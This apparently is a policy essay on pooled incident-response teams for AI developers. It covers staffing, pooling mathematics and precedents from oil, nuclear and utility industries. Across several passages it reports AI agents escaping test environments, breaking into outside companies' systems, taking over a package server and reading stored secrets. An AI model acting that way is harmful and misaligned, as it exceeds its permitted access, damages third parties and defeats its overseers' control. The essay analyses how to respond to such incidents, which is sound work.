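Governments struggle to hire the people they would need. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI's recruitment notice cites a "severe shortage of candidates" as the reason for using special hiring rules. Kratsios wants skilled people to join the government for limited "tours of duty", and NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special pay authorities.

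Money clearly helps with staffing, since the UK institute has a much larger staff than its American counterpart. Tours of duty are more awkward for a response team than for a testing centre. An engineer on leave from one developer could be working inside a rival's systems during a crisis while planning to return to their old employer in six months. A government could bar responders from handling incidents at their former employer's competitors, but there are so few large developers that this might rule out most of the candidates.

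Critics would probably be right that a government team is too slow for the first hours of an incident at a large developer, because the company's own engineers can already get into the systems. Supporters can accept this and still want a public team for later work and for victims. Without one, a small victim would often get no help at all, so public help would be useful even if it took a day to arrive.

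Governments can also make some decisions before an incident starts. Gruetzemacher compares automatic controls on AI systems to the rules that halt trading on stock markets. Regulators approve those halts in advance, so nobody has to find a senior official when prices collapse. A similar rule could require a developer to pause an agent that gained control of a server. A public team could then argue with the developer about when to restart it.

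Political control is a more serious worry, and critics have plenty of evidence from the past year. Transformer reports that the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Officials have since asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. But some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

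Political influence would be a much bigger problem for a team that could shut down a company's systems. An official might order a long shutdown at a developer that had criticised the president, or let a friendly one restart too soon. Government agencies also have interests as customers. NSPM-11 directs them to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or significantly alter an AI system that the military depends on. If such a system began to misbehave, the officials deciding whether to turn it off could be the people relying on it.

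Congress could reduce the risk by giving the team's director a fixed term and defining in law what triggers the team's powers. Responders could recommend a shutdown, but a separate official would decide whether to order it, and a court would quickly review the order. The team could also publish its reports on a set schedule, so that people would notice a missing one. These protections would slow some decisions, and a determined administration might still get around them. A public team that only helped victims would need far fewer protections because it would have little power to abuse.

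Finally, taxpayers might object to paying to clean up after some of the world's richest companies, and free public help would also create moral hazard. Supporters can reply that the public already bears much of the cost when an agent disrupts a hospital or a government portal. A government could also bill the developer that caused the incident and cover the team's standing costs with a levy on all developers.

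## When pooling saves people and equipment, and when it runs short

Six developers will rarely all need a response team in the same week, so together they can manage with fewer teams than they would need separately. This is the main economic argument for pooling, whether developers or taxpayers pay. How much pooling saves depends mostly on how long incidents last and whether one fault can affect several developers at once.

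### The square-root rule

The standard result comes from research on inventory. In *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, Eppen (1979) considered a firm that serves several locations and must choose its stock before it knows demand, losing money if it has stock left over or runs out. Eppen showed that if demand at each location follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), one central stock costs less than separate ones. If the demands are also identical and uncorrelated, the cost of the central stock rises only with the square root of the number of locations.

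The same rule applies to safety stock, the amount a firm holds above average demand to get through periods of high demand. Suppose that each of six developers uses 100 servers for incident work in an average month, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much demand varies) of 30. To have enough in about 98% of months, each developer needs two standard deviations to spare, or 60 extra servers, for a total of 360. If they pool their servers, a busy month at one developer will often fall in a quiet month at another. The standard deviation of their combined demand is √6 × 30, or about 73, so they need only 147 spare servers.

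In general, n sites that pool their safety stock need √n times as much as one site, rather than n times. Pooling doesn't reduce average demand, so the six developers still need 600 servers for ordinary months. Their total falls from 960 to 747, or by 22%.

Eppen also found that pooling saves less the more closely demands move together. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of developers, the pool in this example would need about 275 spare servers. With perfect correlation, it would need all 360, and pooling would save nothing.

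Extreme events reduce the saving too. *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, by Bimpikis and Markakis, models demand where very large values are much more common than a bell curve predicts. In the model, separate stocks at n sites cost n^((α−1)/α) times as much as a pooled one, where a lower α means more frequent extremes. A normal distribution has an α of 2, which gives the square-root rule, so pooling six sites cuts costs by 59%. At an α of 1.2, which other researchers estimated for book sales on Amazon, pooling cuts costs by only about 26%.

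The sizes of AI incidents may well be heavy-tailed. One incident might involve a single agent opening the wrong website, while the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents. There have been too few incidents to estimate α, so planners should treat the square-root rule as the optimistic case.

### Six developers and two teams

A developer either needs a response team or it doesn't, so for teams it is easier to count the possibilities directly. In this invented example, each of six developers has a 5% chance of needing a team in any given week, and each response takes a week. If they keep separate teams, they need six. If they share two, the pool is large enough whenever no more than two of them call:

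- The chance that nobody calls is 0.95⁶, or 73.51%.
- The chance that exactly one developer calls is 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or 23.21%.
- The chance that exactly two call is 15 × 0.05² × 0.95⁴, or 3.05%. There are 15 ways to choose two developers from six.

These add up to 99.78%, so two teams are not enough in about 0.22% of weeks, or roughly once every eight or nine years. This calculation assumes the developers' needs are independent.

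Suppose that a common cause, such as a flaw in shared software, also strikes all six developers in 1% of weeks. Two teams always fall short in those weeks, and in the other 99% they still fall short 0.22% of the time. Shortages then occur in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0022, or about 1.2%, of weeks, which is roughly one every 19 months.

If each person works an average of 35 of the week's 168 hours, after allowing for holidays, illness and training, staffing one post around the clock takes 4.8 people. A team with eight posts needs about 38.

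| Teams | People | Weeks with a shortage, independent needs | Weeks with a shortage, common cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 77 | 0.22% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 115 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 230 | None | None |

Two pooled teams therefore need 153 fewer people than six separate ones. Each pooled team would also get more practice, responding to incidents in nearly eight weeks a year, compared with fewer than three for a separate team. A cheaper roster could staff two of the eight posts overnight and keep people for the rest on call at home, and two teams would still cost about a third as much as six. These figures hold only if members supply the staff they promise, which they may have reasons not to do.

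The third team is a poor use of money if common causes are the main worry. It removes nearly all the shortages from independent incidents, but not those in the 1% of weeks when every developer calls for help. A common cause leaves four developers without help, whereas independent incidents that exhaust the pool usually leave one. In this example, about 95% of all unanswered calls come from common causes.

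A third team makes more sense if responses last longer. METR and Redwood made their last visit to OpenAI nearly four weeks after the company had traced the attack. If every call kept a team busy for four weeks, a developer would have an 18.5% chance of needing one in any given week. Two teams would then be too few in about 8% of weeks, even without a common cause, and three would be too few in 1.3%. It might be cheaper for the team to hand long investigations to contractors once it had contained the incident.

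### One fault at four developers

A single misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment has already caused incidents for four developers. It gave models internet access during security tests, and some of them broke into real companies' systems. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed in September that the breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of the same issue. The break-in at Hugging Face had a different cause. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, explain that OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet.

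Two pooled teams would have been very busy in late July. OpenAI was still shutting down its research model after the Hugging Face attack when Irregular told the developers about their breaches, so it had reason to call the teams twice, which the six-developer example does not allow for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* says OpenAI also reported in early August that the UK's AI Security Institute had noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test.

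Searching old records would have added to the load. Anthropic says it began reviewing its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. This suggests that Anthropic was slow to detect its earliest breach, from April, rather than slow to disclose it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Only AI can read that much text. When several developers have to search their records in the same week, they all need computing time at once, so this part of a reserve is especially likely to run short.

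A common cause can also save work, which the invented example leaves out. Four developers with the same fault need only one investigation of it. One team could have examined Irregular's test environment, worked out which settings were wrong, and sent every client a list of signs to look for. The developers would still have had to search their own records and warn their own victims. A pool therefore saves more work in diagnosing a common fault than in cleaning up after it.

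At first, nobody may know how many developers a fault affects. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined in August to say whether other clients had the same problem. Google did not confirm its case until September. Developers could contractually require testing companies to tell the pool's duty officer which members use a faulty system.

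A common cause becomes more likely as the number of calls in a week rises. In the six-developer example, it accounts for about 4% of the weeks with at least one call, 24% of those with at least two, and 82% of those with three or more. A duty officer who receives a second call should therefore ask whether the callers share a supplier before sending out the last team.

### What to copy and what to ration

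Software is the easiest part of a reserve to share, because one developer can use it without leaving less for the others. If the pool pays for a tool that finds hidden messages between agents, it can send copies to all six developers in the same hour. The same is true of playbooks, warnings and the settings that fix a common fault. The pool pays for each of these once, so pooling them saves money even when all six developers need help in the same week.

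A shared pool has to ration responders' hours and computing time. An investigator reading one developer's logs can't read another's at the same time, and a server can't replay two incidents at once at full speed. Cash is also limited, though a fund can spread payments over months. Anyone can copy the weights of a log-reading model, but running it takes servers, which are limited. Pooling doesn't help much with clean backups, because a copy of one developer's model won't restore another's, although members could share secure storage.

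The simplest way to ration help is first come, first served. It is quick and hard to dispute, but it favours developers with good monitoring, who probably need help least. It also encourages members to call early just to hold a place in the queue.

The charter proposed earlier forbids sending help first to those who pay most. Large developers would be more willing to fund the pool if they got that priority, but they have their own reason to accept the rule, because an agent left running at a small company could eventually reach theirs.

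Splitting responders equally among developers works badly, even if it seems fair. Two teams have 16 people on duty in total, so six developers would get fewer than three each. That may be enough to give advice, but probably not to contain an incident and preserve the evidence. Computing time is easier to divide, because a server can pause one job and start another. The pool could run quick searches for active agents at all six developers before starting long replays for any of them.

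The charter ranks calls by severity, which does the most to limit harm, and breaks ties in favor of the member less able to cope. But severity is hard to judge in the first hour, and callers have a reason to exaggerate it. The duty officer could ask every caller the same few factual questions, such as whether the agent is still running and whose systems it has reached, and review the order every few hours. The tiebreaker can also move a member up the queue for cutting its own staff, so each member should have to keep a minimum number of its own responders.

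For a common-cause incident, the charter should also require one team to go to whichever developer or supplier has the best evidence of the fault, even if that organisation is in little danger, because a fix found there will help everyone. The other team should go where an agent is still spreading. A developer in serious trouble might object, so members should agree to this rule beforehand.

In 2020, every state wanted masks from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, and the US government had to ration them. New York City asked for 2.2 million N95 masks and at one point had received 78,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *'Better than a bandana or scarf'*. Oregon had received about 10% of the supplies it requested. The Congressional Research Service's *National Stockpiles* warns that the agency leading a response may have to rank users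 when demand exceeds what the stockpile's planners expected. AI developers have the same reason to decide in advance who gets help first, since a fault they share could make them all need it at once.

### What a shared team doesn't know

The sums so far are too generous to pooling because they treat a pooled responder as equal to one who works at the affected developer. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) studied heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals within short periods. When a surgeon had recently done more operations at a hospital, that surgeon's patients there were less likely to die. Extra operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. The paper found preliminary evidence that this was due to the surgeon's familiarity with each hospital's own resources.

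Investigating an AI agent is very different from heart surgery, but the finding weakens the argument that a shared team would respond better because it would see more incidents than a company's own team. Its experience at OpenAI might help it less at Anthropic than supporters of pooling expect. Lessons about agents' behaviour should carry over, but knowing which manager can halt a run outside working hours is useful at only one company.

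The pool could assign each responder one developer to get to know well through regular visits and drills. An eight-post team could then have one specialist on duty for each of the six developers, plus two generalists. But if one developer called for help, only one person on the team would know its systems in detail. Adding specialists for that developer would leave fewer people who knew the others, and adding enough specialists for every developer would recreate six separate teams. Developers could reduce the problem by using the same log formats and the same names for emergency controls.

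Pooling also delays the start of a response. On 19 July, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after its monitoring tool raised the alarm. In that time, an outside team would have had to answer the call, log in, understand the alert and stop the tests. Even with accounts set up and terms agreed in advance, that is little time for people who don't work there. Bimpikis and Markakis note that the square-root rule assumes no extra cost for serving a location from the centre. For AI incidents, the rule also leaves out this delay.

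### A small team inside and a larger one outside

A two-tier design keeps a small team at each developer and pools the rest. The in-house team would answer alerts, halt agents and preserve evidence. It would call the pooled team if it needed more investigators, special tools or help with victims.

Suppose each of the six developers keeps two posts staffed around the clock, which takes about 10 people per developer, or 58 in total. Suppose too that these teams can handle half of the independent incidents alone, so each developer's weekly chance of needing the pool falls from 5% to 2.5%. A fault common to all six developers would still make them all call on the pool.

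| Design | People | Weeks when the pool falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate teams of eight posts | 230 | No pool |
| Two pooled teams only | 77 | 1.2% |
| In-house pairs and one pooled team | 96 | 1.9% |
| In-house pairs and two pooled teams | 134 | 1.0% |

In-house pairs with one pooled team look like the best use of people. This design needs 19 more people than two pooled teams alone, and the pool runs short more often. But a developer whose call to the pool goes unanswered still has two people on duty who know its systems, even when all six developers call at once. The design needs 134 fewer people than six full teams, and the real difference may be larger because the federal practices already expect developers to have people watching their agents. The result depends on a guess that the in-house pairs handle half of the incidents.

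Ten people would be a quarter of the staff at a 40-person company. A developer that small could staff just one post overnight, or share night cover with other small companies.

Research on computer servers supports keeping most capacity local and pooling a small part. *On the Power of Centralization in Distributed Processing* (Xu, 2011) models many stations, each with its own server, and one central server that helps whichever station has the longest queue. When all capacity is local and the stations are nearly full, halving the spare capacity roughly doubles the average queue. If the central server has even a small share of the capacity, each halving adds only a fixed amount to the average queue.

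Xu's model assumes a very large number of busy stations with independent streams of work. Six mostly idle response teams fit that assumption poorly, but thousands of computing jobs fit it better, so the model supports a small central reserve of servers more strongly than a small central response team.

*Sharing within limits* (2018) examines a closer case, in which a request is lost if nobody is free to take it. Small providers need proportionately more resources than large ones to give the same level of service, so they have more to gain from sharing. The paper proposes partial pooling, in which two providers manage their own requests but share some of their servers. Developers could do something similar through mutual aid, by promising to lend a fixed number of responders and keeping the rest for their own incidents.

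The medical stockpile also stores its supplies in tiers. People exposed to some chemical weapons need treatment within minutes, so the government keeps antidotes at more than 1,340 sites around the country, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023). Packages of general supplies can reach any part of the United States within 12 hours. These packages are less than 5% of the stockpile, and most of the rest stays in warehouses until officials know what an emergency requires. An AI reserve could use similar tiers, with shutdown controls at the developer, a pooled team available within an hour or two, and extra servers and contractors available within a day.

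### How quickly a reserve goes out of date

A reserve can also fail because its owners neglect it between emergencies. The US government sent out about 85 million N95 masks from its stockpile during the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009. Industry groups and public health officials asked it to replace them, but it never fully did. By March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 masks and another 5 million past their expiry date, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. The usable N95 masks and the stockpile's 30 million surgical masks together came to about 1% of what the country would need in a severe pandemic.

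The stockpile's managers had money but spent it on other threats. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the health department committed nearly $5 billion to medical supplies between 2015 and 2021, not counting COVID-19 funds. Most of that money went to supplies for anthrax and smallpox. From 2015 to 2019, the department made no purchase of protective equipment worth more than $1 million. It also failed to complete the expert reviews that should have guided purchases for 2020 to 2022.

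Failure to restock the masks did more damage than their age. *Strategies for Optimizing the Supply of N95 Filtering Facepiece Respirators* cites a study of stockpiled masks past their expiry date, in which 98% of the models tested still met the standard. Kuiken and Gottron think demand would probably have exceeded supply even with full restocking, because the stockpile was never designed for a long nationwide emergency. Even 85 million masks would have been less than 3% of the estimated need. A pandemic is a common-cause incident for hospitals, so a reserve sized for local emergencies was bound to run out.

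The people who run an AI reserve could make the same mistakes. They might spend most of the budget preparing for the theft of model weights or a global cyberattack and let the duty desk's contact list go out of date. After two or three quiet years, members would also be tempted to cut the budget.

AI response tools probably go out of date much faster than masks, although nobody seems to have measured how fast. A contact list is wrong as soon as someone on it changes jobs. A playbook may fail when a developer changes the software that runs its agents. A monitor tested on one model may miss the behaviour of the next, and a model chosen this year to read logs may be too weak to follow next year's agents. Servers stay useful for several years, but developers could rent them more easily than any other part of the reserve.

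Some defences may last only days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five days after OpenAI rebuilt the package server the agents had taken over.

Using a reserve for ordinary work can keep it fresh. The US stockpile has paid some suppliers to store its goods, sell the older items to regular customers, and restock with new ones. Kuiken and Gottron point out that this works only if there are enough regular customers to buy the goods before they expire. The health department ended all these contracts in 2017, partly because it thought they cost too much, and began issuing them again during the COVID-19 pandemic.

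This method should suit computing time very well, because developers use huge numbers of servers every day. The pool could pay for the right to take over some of them within an hour, and their owners could train models on them the rest of the time. Specialised forensic tools have few everyday users, so the pool would have to create regular work for them. It could test its tools every three months on records from each member's newest agents, with some evidence deliberately hidden, and replace any tool that missed it.

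## How shared response works in oil, nuclear power and electricity

Oil companies, nuclear plant operators and electric utilities have shared emergency equipment and crews for decades. In each industry, one company's accident can cost the others money or reduce public trust in them, as it could in AI. Each industry has had to decide who owns the shared resources, who pays for them, and what every company must still keep for itself.

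### Tanker spills and the Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and caused the largest US oil spill up to that time. That June, a task force of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, reported that neither companies nor government could deal with a tanker spill of that size, according to MarineLink's *Marine Spill Response Corporation*. Twenty oil companies then began planning a joint response organisation.

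Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. It requires anyone who transports oil in US coastal waters to secure by contract the resources to respond to a worst-case spill, according to Environmental Expert's *Marine Spill Response Corporation*. A shipping company therefore needs an agreement with someone who owns boats that skim oil off the water, but it doesn't have to own them itself. It is not allowed to carry oil without an approved response plan. These rules gave companies a strong reason to pay for a shared fleet.

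The industry set up the Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC), a not-for-profit company, within weeks of the Act. A separate body, the Marine Preservation Association, pays for its equipment and running costs. The association's members own, ship or receive oil, but they do not direct MSRC's operations. When MSRC began, its board members could not have ties to the oil industry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Petroleum Industry Forms Oil Spill Response Organization*. The charter sketched earlier for an AI response team is less strict, since the team's members would elect three of its nine directors.

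A company must join the association before it can hire MSRC or name it in a response plan, according to MSRC's *Become a Customer*. MSRC can therefore exclude companies that don't pay, and the law gives companies a strong reason to avoid exclusion. In 1991, MSRC's president, Costello, projected a five-year, $800 million programme with five regional centres (*Best Effort Response To Cleaning Up Oil Spills*). The fleet now includes 114 response vessels and storage for 650,000 barrels of oil, according to NOIA, an offshore energy trade association.

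A national response pool can leave the most remote places to other organisations. MSRC covers every Coast Guard port zone except those in Alaska, where the accident that led to its creation took place. Alaska has its own response organisations, and the U.S. *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* has separate provisions for Prince William Sound, including rules on equipment and personnel.

The Act also made spillers pay for the clean-up and for the damage to businesses and nature. Because that money can take years to arrive, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund covers the government's initial costs. Oil companies pay into it, mostly through a tax on each barrel. Congress created the fund in 1986 but did not authorise its use until 1990, as NOAA, the US ocean agency, points out. The fund therefore could not pay for anything when the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

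Responders also needed legal protection. The Act shields them from most claims over damage caused by honest mistakes, as long as they follow the government's response plan. Most states adopted similar provisions, according to the Nippon Foundation. An engineer responding to an AI incident would want the same protection if they shut down the wrong server at a hospital.

### The gap under the sea in 2010

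On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and left a well open nearly 5,000 feet below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed for 87 days, and the government estimated that more than 4.9 million barrels escaped, according to *Interior Has Strengthened Its Oversight of Subsea Well Containment* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

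By then the industry had had a legal duty to plan, a shared fleet and a trust fund for 20 years, but it lacked a quick way to close the well. BP, the well's operator, tried several methods before it succeeded with a capping stack, a set of valves that fits over a well after a blowout. Few capping stacks existed at the time, and companies had little equipment to support work at that depth. According to World Oil's *Offshore in depth*, operators had assumed they were well prepared for a spill on the seabed.

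The 1989 task force had studied tanker spills, which are limited to what the ship carries. MSRC's boats deal with oil on the surface, so they could not stop the well from leaking. The government estimated in August 2010 that skimmers had recovered only about 3% of the oil. Even MSRC's present storage would hold about 13% of the oil that escaped, although crews can empty the tanks and refill them.

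Requiring companies to plan had not closed this gap. BP had an approved response plan for the Gulf, but it listed walruses, which do not live there, among the local wildlife. This suggests nobody had read the plan closely. An AI developer could just as easily file a plan that names a response team without checking that the team can stop its agents.

Public money worked better. Trout finds that the responsible companies first relied on the government's emergency services and funds, though the government seems to have recovered most of its costs later. The trust fund was meant to provide this early money, and it meant responders did not have to wait for a court to decide who was at fault.

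On 21 July 2010, six days after BP capped the well, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips committed to building a shared containment system, according to a timeline in *Marine Well Containment Company* by Massey (2011), the company's chief executive. NS Energy reported that they pledged $1 billion for the initial costs, not including operation and maintenance. They formed the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) in December and had an interim system ready on 17 February 2011.

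The Interior Department had suspended deepwater drilling after the accident. In November 2010 it told operators that it would check whether they had access to equipment for containing a blowout and could deploy it promptly. It issued the first permit under its new guidance on 28 February 2011, 11 days after the interim system was ready.

In *Gulf of Mexico*, Massey (2011) told Congress that the interim system could handle 60,000 barrels of fluid a day. That was only slightly more than the Deepwater Horizon well had released, which averaged about 56,000 barrels a day, and MWCC planned to raise the limit to 100,000. MWCC had ten members by then, including BP, each with an equal share and an equal vote. Other operators could buy access for a single well.

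A second pool, the Helix Well Containment Group, formed around one service company whose equipment had helped in the 2010 response. GAO counted 24 members of various sizes, some of which also belonged to MWCC. Every operator that received a permit under the new rules had a contract with at least one of the pools. A smaller operator could therefore contract with Helix if it disliked the terms that the largest companies offered. AI start-ups would not have that choice if there were only one shared response body.

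Members of both pools also promise to lend each other equipment. But the operator of the well stays in charge and has to arrange much of the response itself. GAO notes that it usually has to find the ship that carries the capping stack to the well, along with underwater robots and equipment to clear wreckage. It also has to adapt the pool's general plan to the pressure and depth of its own well.

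The system's known record since 2010 consists mostly of tests. In July 2012, the US government held its first drill to deploy well-control equipment to the ultra-deep seabed of the Gulf, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Deepwater Horizon Response & Restoration* (2012). In another test, described in JPT's *Well integrity/control*, more than 100 people from operating companies helped MWCC run one of its vessels for 24 hours. They used harmless substitutes for oil and gas because real fuel would have been costly and dangerous.

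GAO found weaknesses in government supervision of the pools. In early 2012, the Interior Department had no regular schedule for inspecting containment equipment and had not said how often it would include blowouts in its surprise drills. Officials relied on the industry to tell them when equipment was out of service. They thought this acceptable because the Gulf had many spare vessels and several capping stacks, but other waters had far less equipment.

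One of the most useful results of the new system was software that estimates whether a well would burst if a capping stack closed it. Interior began developing it and finished it with help from the industry. On at least 12 occasions, an operator strengthened its design as a result. Interior sometimes had more geological data than the operator, so it could point out a danger the company had missed. A body with records from several AI developers might be able to do the same before a training run starts.

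### Nuclear inspections and shared equipment

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US nuclear operators responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body they fund through dues. It inspects plants, collects good practices, and gives each operator a report card and recommendations. INPO mainly works to prevent accidents, so it resembles the planned standards body for AI more than a response team.

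INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it has two stronger tools. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. INPO can also turn to the government. Trout describes a case in which INPO gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) damaging information about a plant owner, leading to the removal of the owner's two most senior executives.

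Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation and partly credits the government. The NRC can take away an operator's licence, and the prospect of stricter rules gives the industry a reason to keep policing itself. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum is still very far from being similar.

A shared reputation can also make companies secretive. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built the reactor, and embarrassing details about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, Trout reports, and the case ended abruptly. AI developers that jointly owned a response team could likewise be tempted to bury its findings.

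The industry's shared equipment dates from the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. A long loss of power forced workers to improvise ways of cooling the reactors, and three of them melted down. A year later, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for events worse than those they had been designed to survive. The response has three phases:

1. The plant copes with equipment that is permanently installed.
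2. Staff bring out portable pumps and generators stored on the site.
3. More equipment arrives from outside and keeps the plant safe until normal systems work again.

Each company pays for and maintains everything in the first two phases. The third depends on two warehouses, in Memphis and Phoenix, run by an industry group called SAFER (Strategic Alliance for FLEX Emergency Response). Every nuclear operating company in the country has a contract with SAFER, according to *National SAFER Response Centers*, a white paper by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The legal entity behind SAFER is a membership corporation with no owners.

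A duty officer answers calls at any hour and starts an automated call-out, and staff reach a control centre within one hour. They choose a warehouse and decide whether to send the equipment by road or air. Trucks should cover about 720 miles in 16 hours, so equipment for plants farther away goes by air. If the roads to the plant are blocked, helicopters carry the equipment, so most items weigh less than 8,000 pounds. The first piece should reach the plant within 24 hours. SAFER's technicians also travel to the plant and teach its staff how to run the machines.

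Planners sized the reserve by estimating how many reactors one disaster could disable. They divided the country into ten regions by natural hazard and concluded that the number was four. Each warehouse therefore holds enough equipment for four reactors, plus a spare of each pump and generator to allow for maintenance. They placed the two warehouses so that a single disaster would not hit both.

A survey of every reactor helped them decide what to buy. Equipment that suited more than 70% of reactors went into the shared stock. Operators that needed something else formed smaller groups and bought it together.

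The NRC watched two delivery exercises, one by road to Three Mile Island and one by air to a plant in Virginia, and reported that the equipment arrived within the required time. But according to the industry's white paper, SAFER had placed a pump at or near each plant beforehand and simulated the long journeys. SAFER separately timed how long workers took to move a set of equipment to an airport and load it onto a plane.

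The NRC's staff were satisfied that plants could comply with the order by relying on the centres, according to an NRC post that Kearney (2014) republished. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, was not convinced that the wider programme would work in a major accident, ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 9 No. 11* reported. No US plant appears to have needed the centres in a real emergency, so it is still unclear whether the programme would work in a major accident. According to NRC's *Inspection of the Implementation of Mitigation Strategies Order*, the agency inspects the programme every three years and alternates between the warehouses, so it visits each one every six years.

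NRC staff later recommended letting one of the warehouses lend equipment for non-nuclear emergencies, according to a commissioner's *Comments on COMSECY-18-0013*. This would make the reserve useful more often, but a pump lent to a flooded city could not be sent to a reactor the same day.

**The Price-Anderson Act** governs compensation after a nuclear accident. Operators must buy private insurance for each plant site. If the damage exceeds that cover, a rule that Congress added in 1975 requires the operators of all US reactors to contribute. NRC rules currently cap each reactor's contribution, called a retrospective assessment, at about $158 million per accident and about $25 million in any one year.

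An operator that owed the full amount would take more than six years to pay it. The money could eventually compensate victims, but it would arrive far too late to hire responders on the first weekend. Private insurers meet early needs by keeping claims staff ready to give people immediate financial help. After Three Mile Island, private insurance paid all the claims, about $71 million including legal costs. The industry has never had to use the shared layer.

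### Storm crews and spare transformers

Electric utilities have had more practice at sharing than the other two industries, because storms cut off power somewhere in the United States every year. A utility that expects serious damage asks for repair crews through a regional group, and other utilities send what they can spare, since there is no central team. The borrower pays the lender's costs but no profit on top. Lending is voluntary, and a utility can call its crews home if a storm turns towards its own customers.

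Hurricane Sandy tested this system in October 2012. More than eight million customers lost power, and tens of thousands of workers came to help. Military aircraft carried crews and trucks from California to New York. But the regional groups suited storms that hit one region at a time, and during Sandy utilities in several regions were looking for the same crews. Afterwards, the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, created a national process for dividing crews when a disaster is too large for the regional groups.

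Crews can't do much if a large transformer is beyond repair. The biggest ones weigh hundreds of tons, manufacturers usually build them to order, and a replacement can take more than a year. Utilities started the Spare Transformer Equipment Program in 2006 in response to the attacks of September 2001. Each participant must keep a certain number of spares and sell them to another participant if terrorists disable a substation and the president declares an emergency.

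That condition is very narrow. In April 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation in California, but the attack did not qualify because there was no presidential declaration. The utility kept its customers supplied by rerouting power. A charter for AI responders could fail in the same way if it covered only confirmed attacks or only catastrophes.

Grid Assurance, a newer company owned by affiliates of several utilities, stores transformers and other equipment. Subscribers pay a regular fee for the right to buy this equipment after disasters, including natural ones. Congress asked the Energy Department to plan a national transformer reserve, but in 2017 the department recommended relying on industry programmes instead.

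### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | What prompted it | Who owns or runs it | What each company keeps | Who pays | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRC | Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Independent non-profit company | Response plan, control of its own response | Oil companies, through a separate association | Could not stop the well in 2010 |
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Exxon Valdez led Congress to authorise it | US government | Liability for its own spills | Oil companies, then whoever caused the spill | Helped pay early costs in 2010 |
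| MWCC | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Its members, in equal shares | Ships, underwater robots, a plan for each well | Members; others pay per well | Drills and tests |
| INPO | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private body funded by operators | All responsibility for running its plants | Members' dues | Higher safety standards, according to Trout |
| SAFER centres | Fukushima, 2011 | Membership corporation and a contractor | Installed and portable equipment at every plant | Operators, by contract | Exercises, partly simulated |
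| Price-Anderson second layer | Congress added it in 1975 | US government sets the rules | Private insurance for each site | All reactor operators, after an accident | Never used |
| Utility mutual aid | Repeated storms | Each utility owns its crews | Its own repair crews | The borrower | Frequent use, strained by Sandy |
| Spare transformer programme | Attacks of September 2001 | Each utility owns its spares | A required number of spares | Each utility buys spares; a borrower buys what it uses | No known transfers after an attack |

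### Sharing with and without a law

The shared fleets and warehouses all help companies meet a legal duty, but companies started work on them before that duty applied. According to the Nippon Foundation, oil companies began planning a joint organisation while Congress was still debating the Oil Pollution Act. The four founders of MWCC committed to the venture almost four months before the Interior Department issued its notice on containment. The nuclear industry agreed to provide off-site equipment in late 2011, before the NRC issued its order in March 2012.

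In each case, the companies could see the threat coming. The government had stopped deepwater drilling when the oil companies made their pledge, so every month without a containment system could cost them money. ExxonMobil's *The energy industry’s joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)* lists allowing new permits as one of the system's purposes. A credible threat can therefore be enough to start a pool. The duty that followed probably helped keep the pools going through quiet years, because a company that left would need another way to get its permit. MWCC had ten members in 2011 and nine in a later count in AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project*.

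Mutual aid between utilities is the clearest counterexample. It has lasted for decades even though no federal law requires utilities to lend their crews. State regulators expect utilities to restore power quickly, which encourages utilities to join. They also have a reason of their own to join, since a utility that sends crews to Florida this year may need Florida's help next year.

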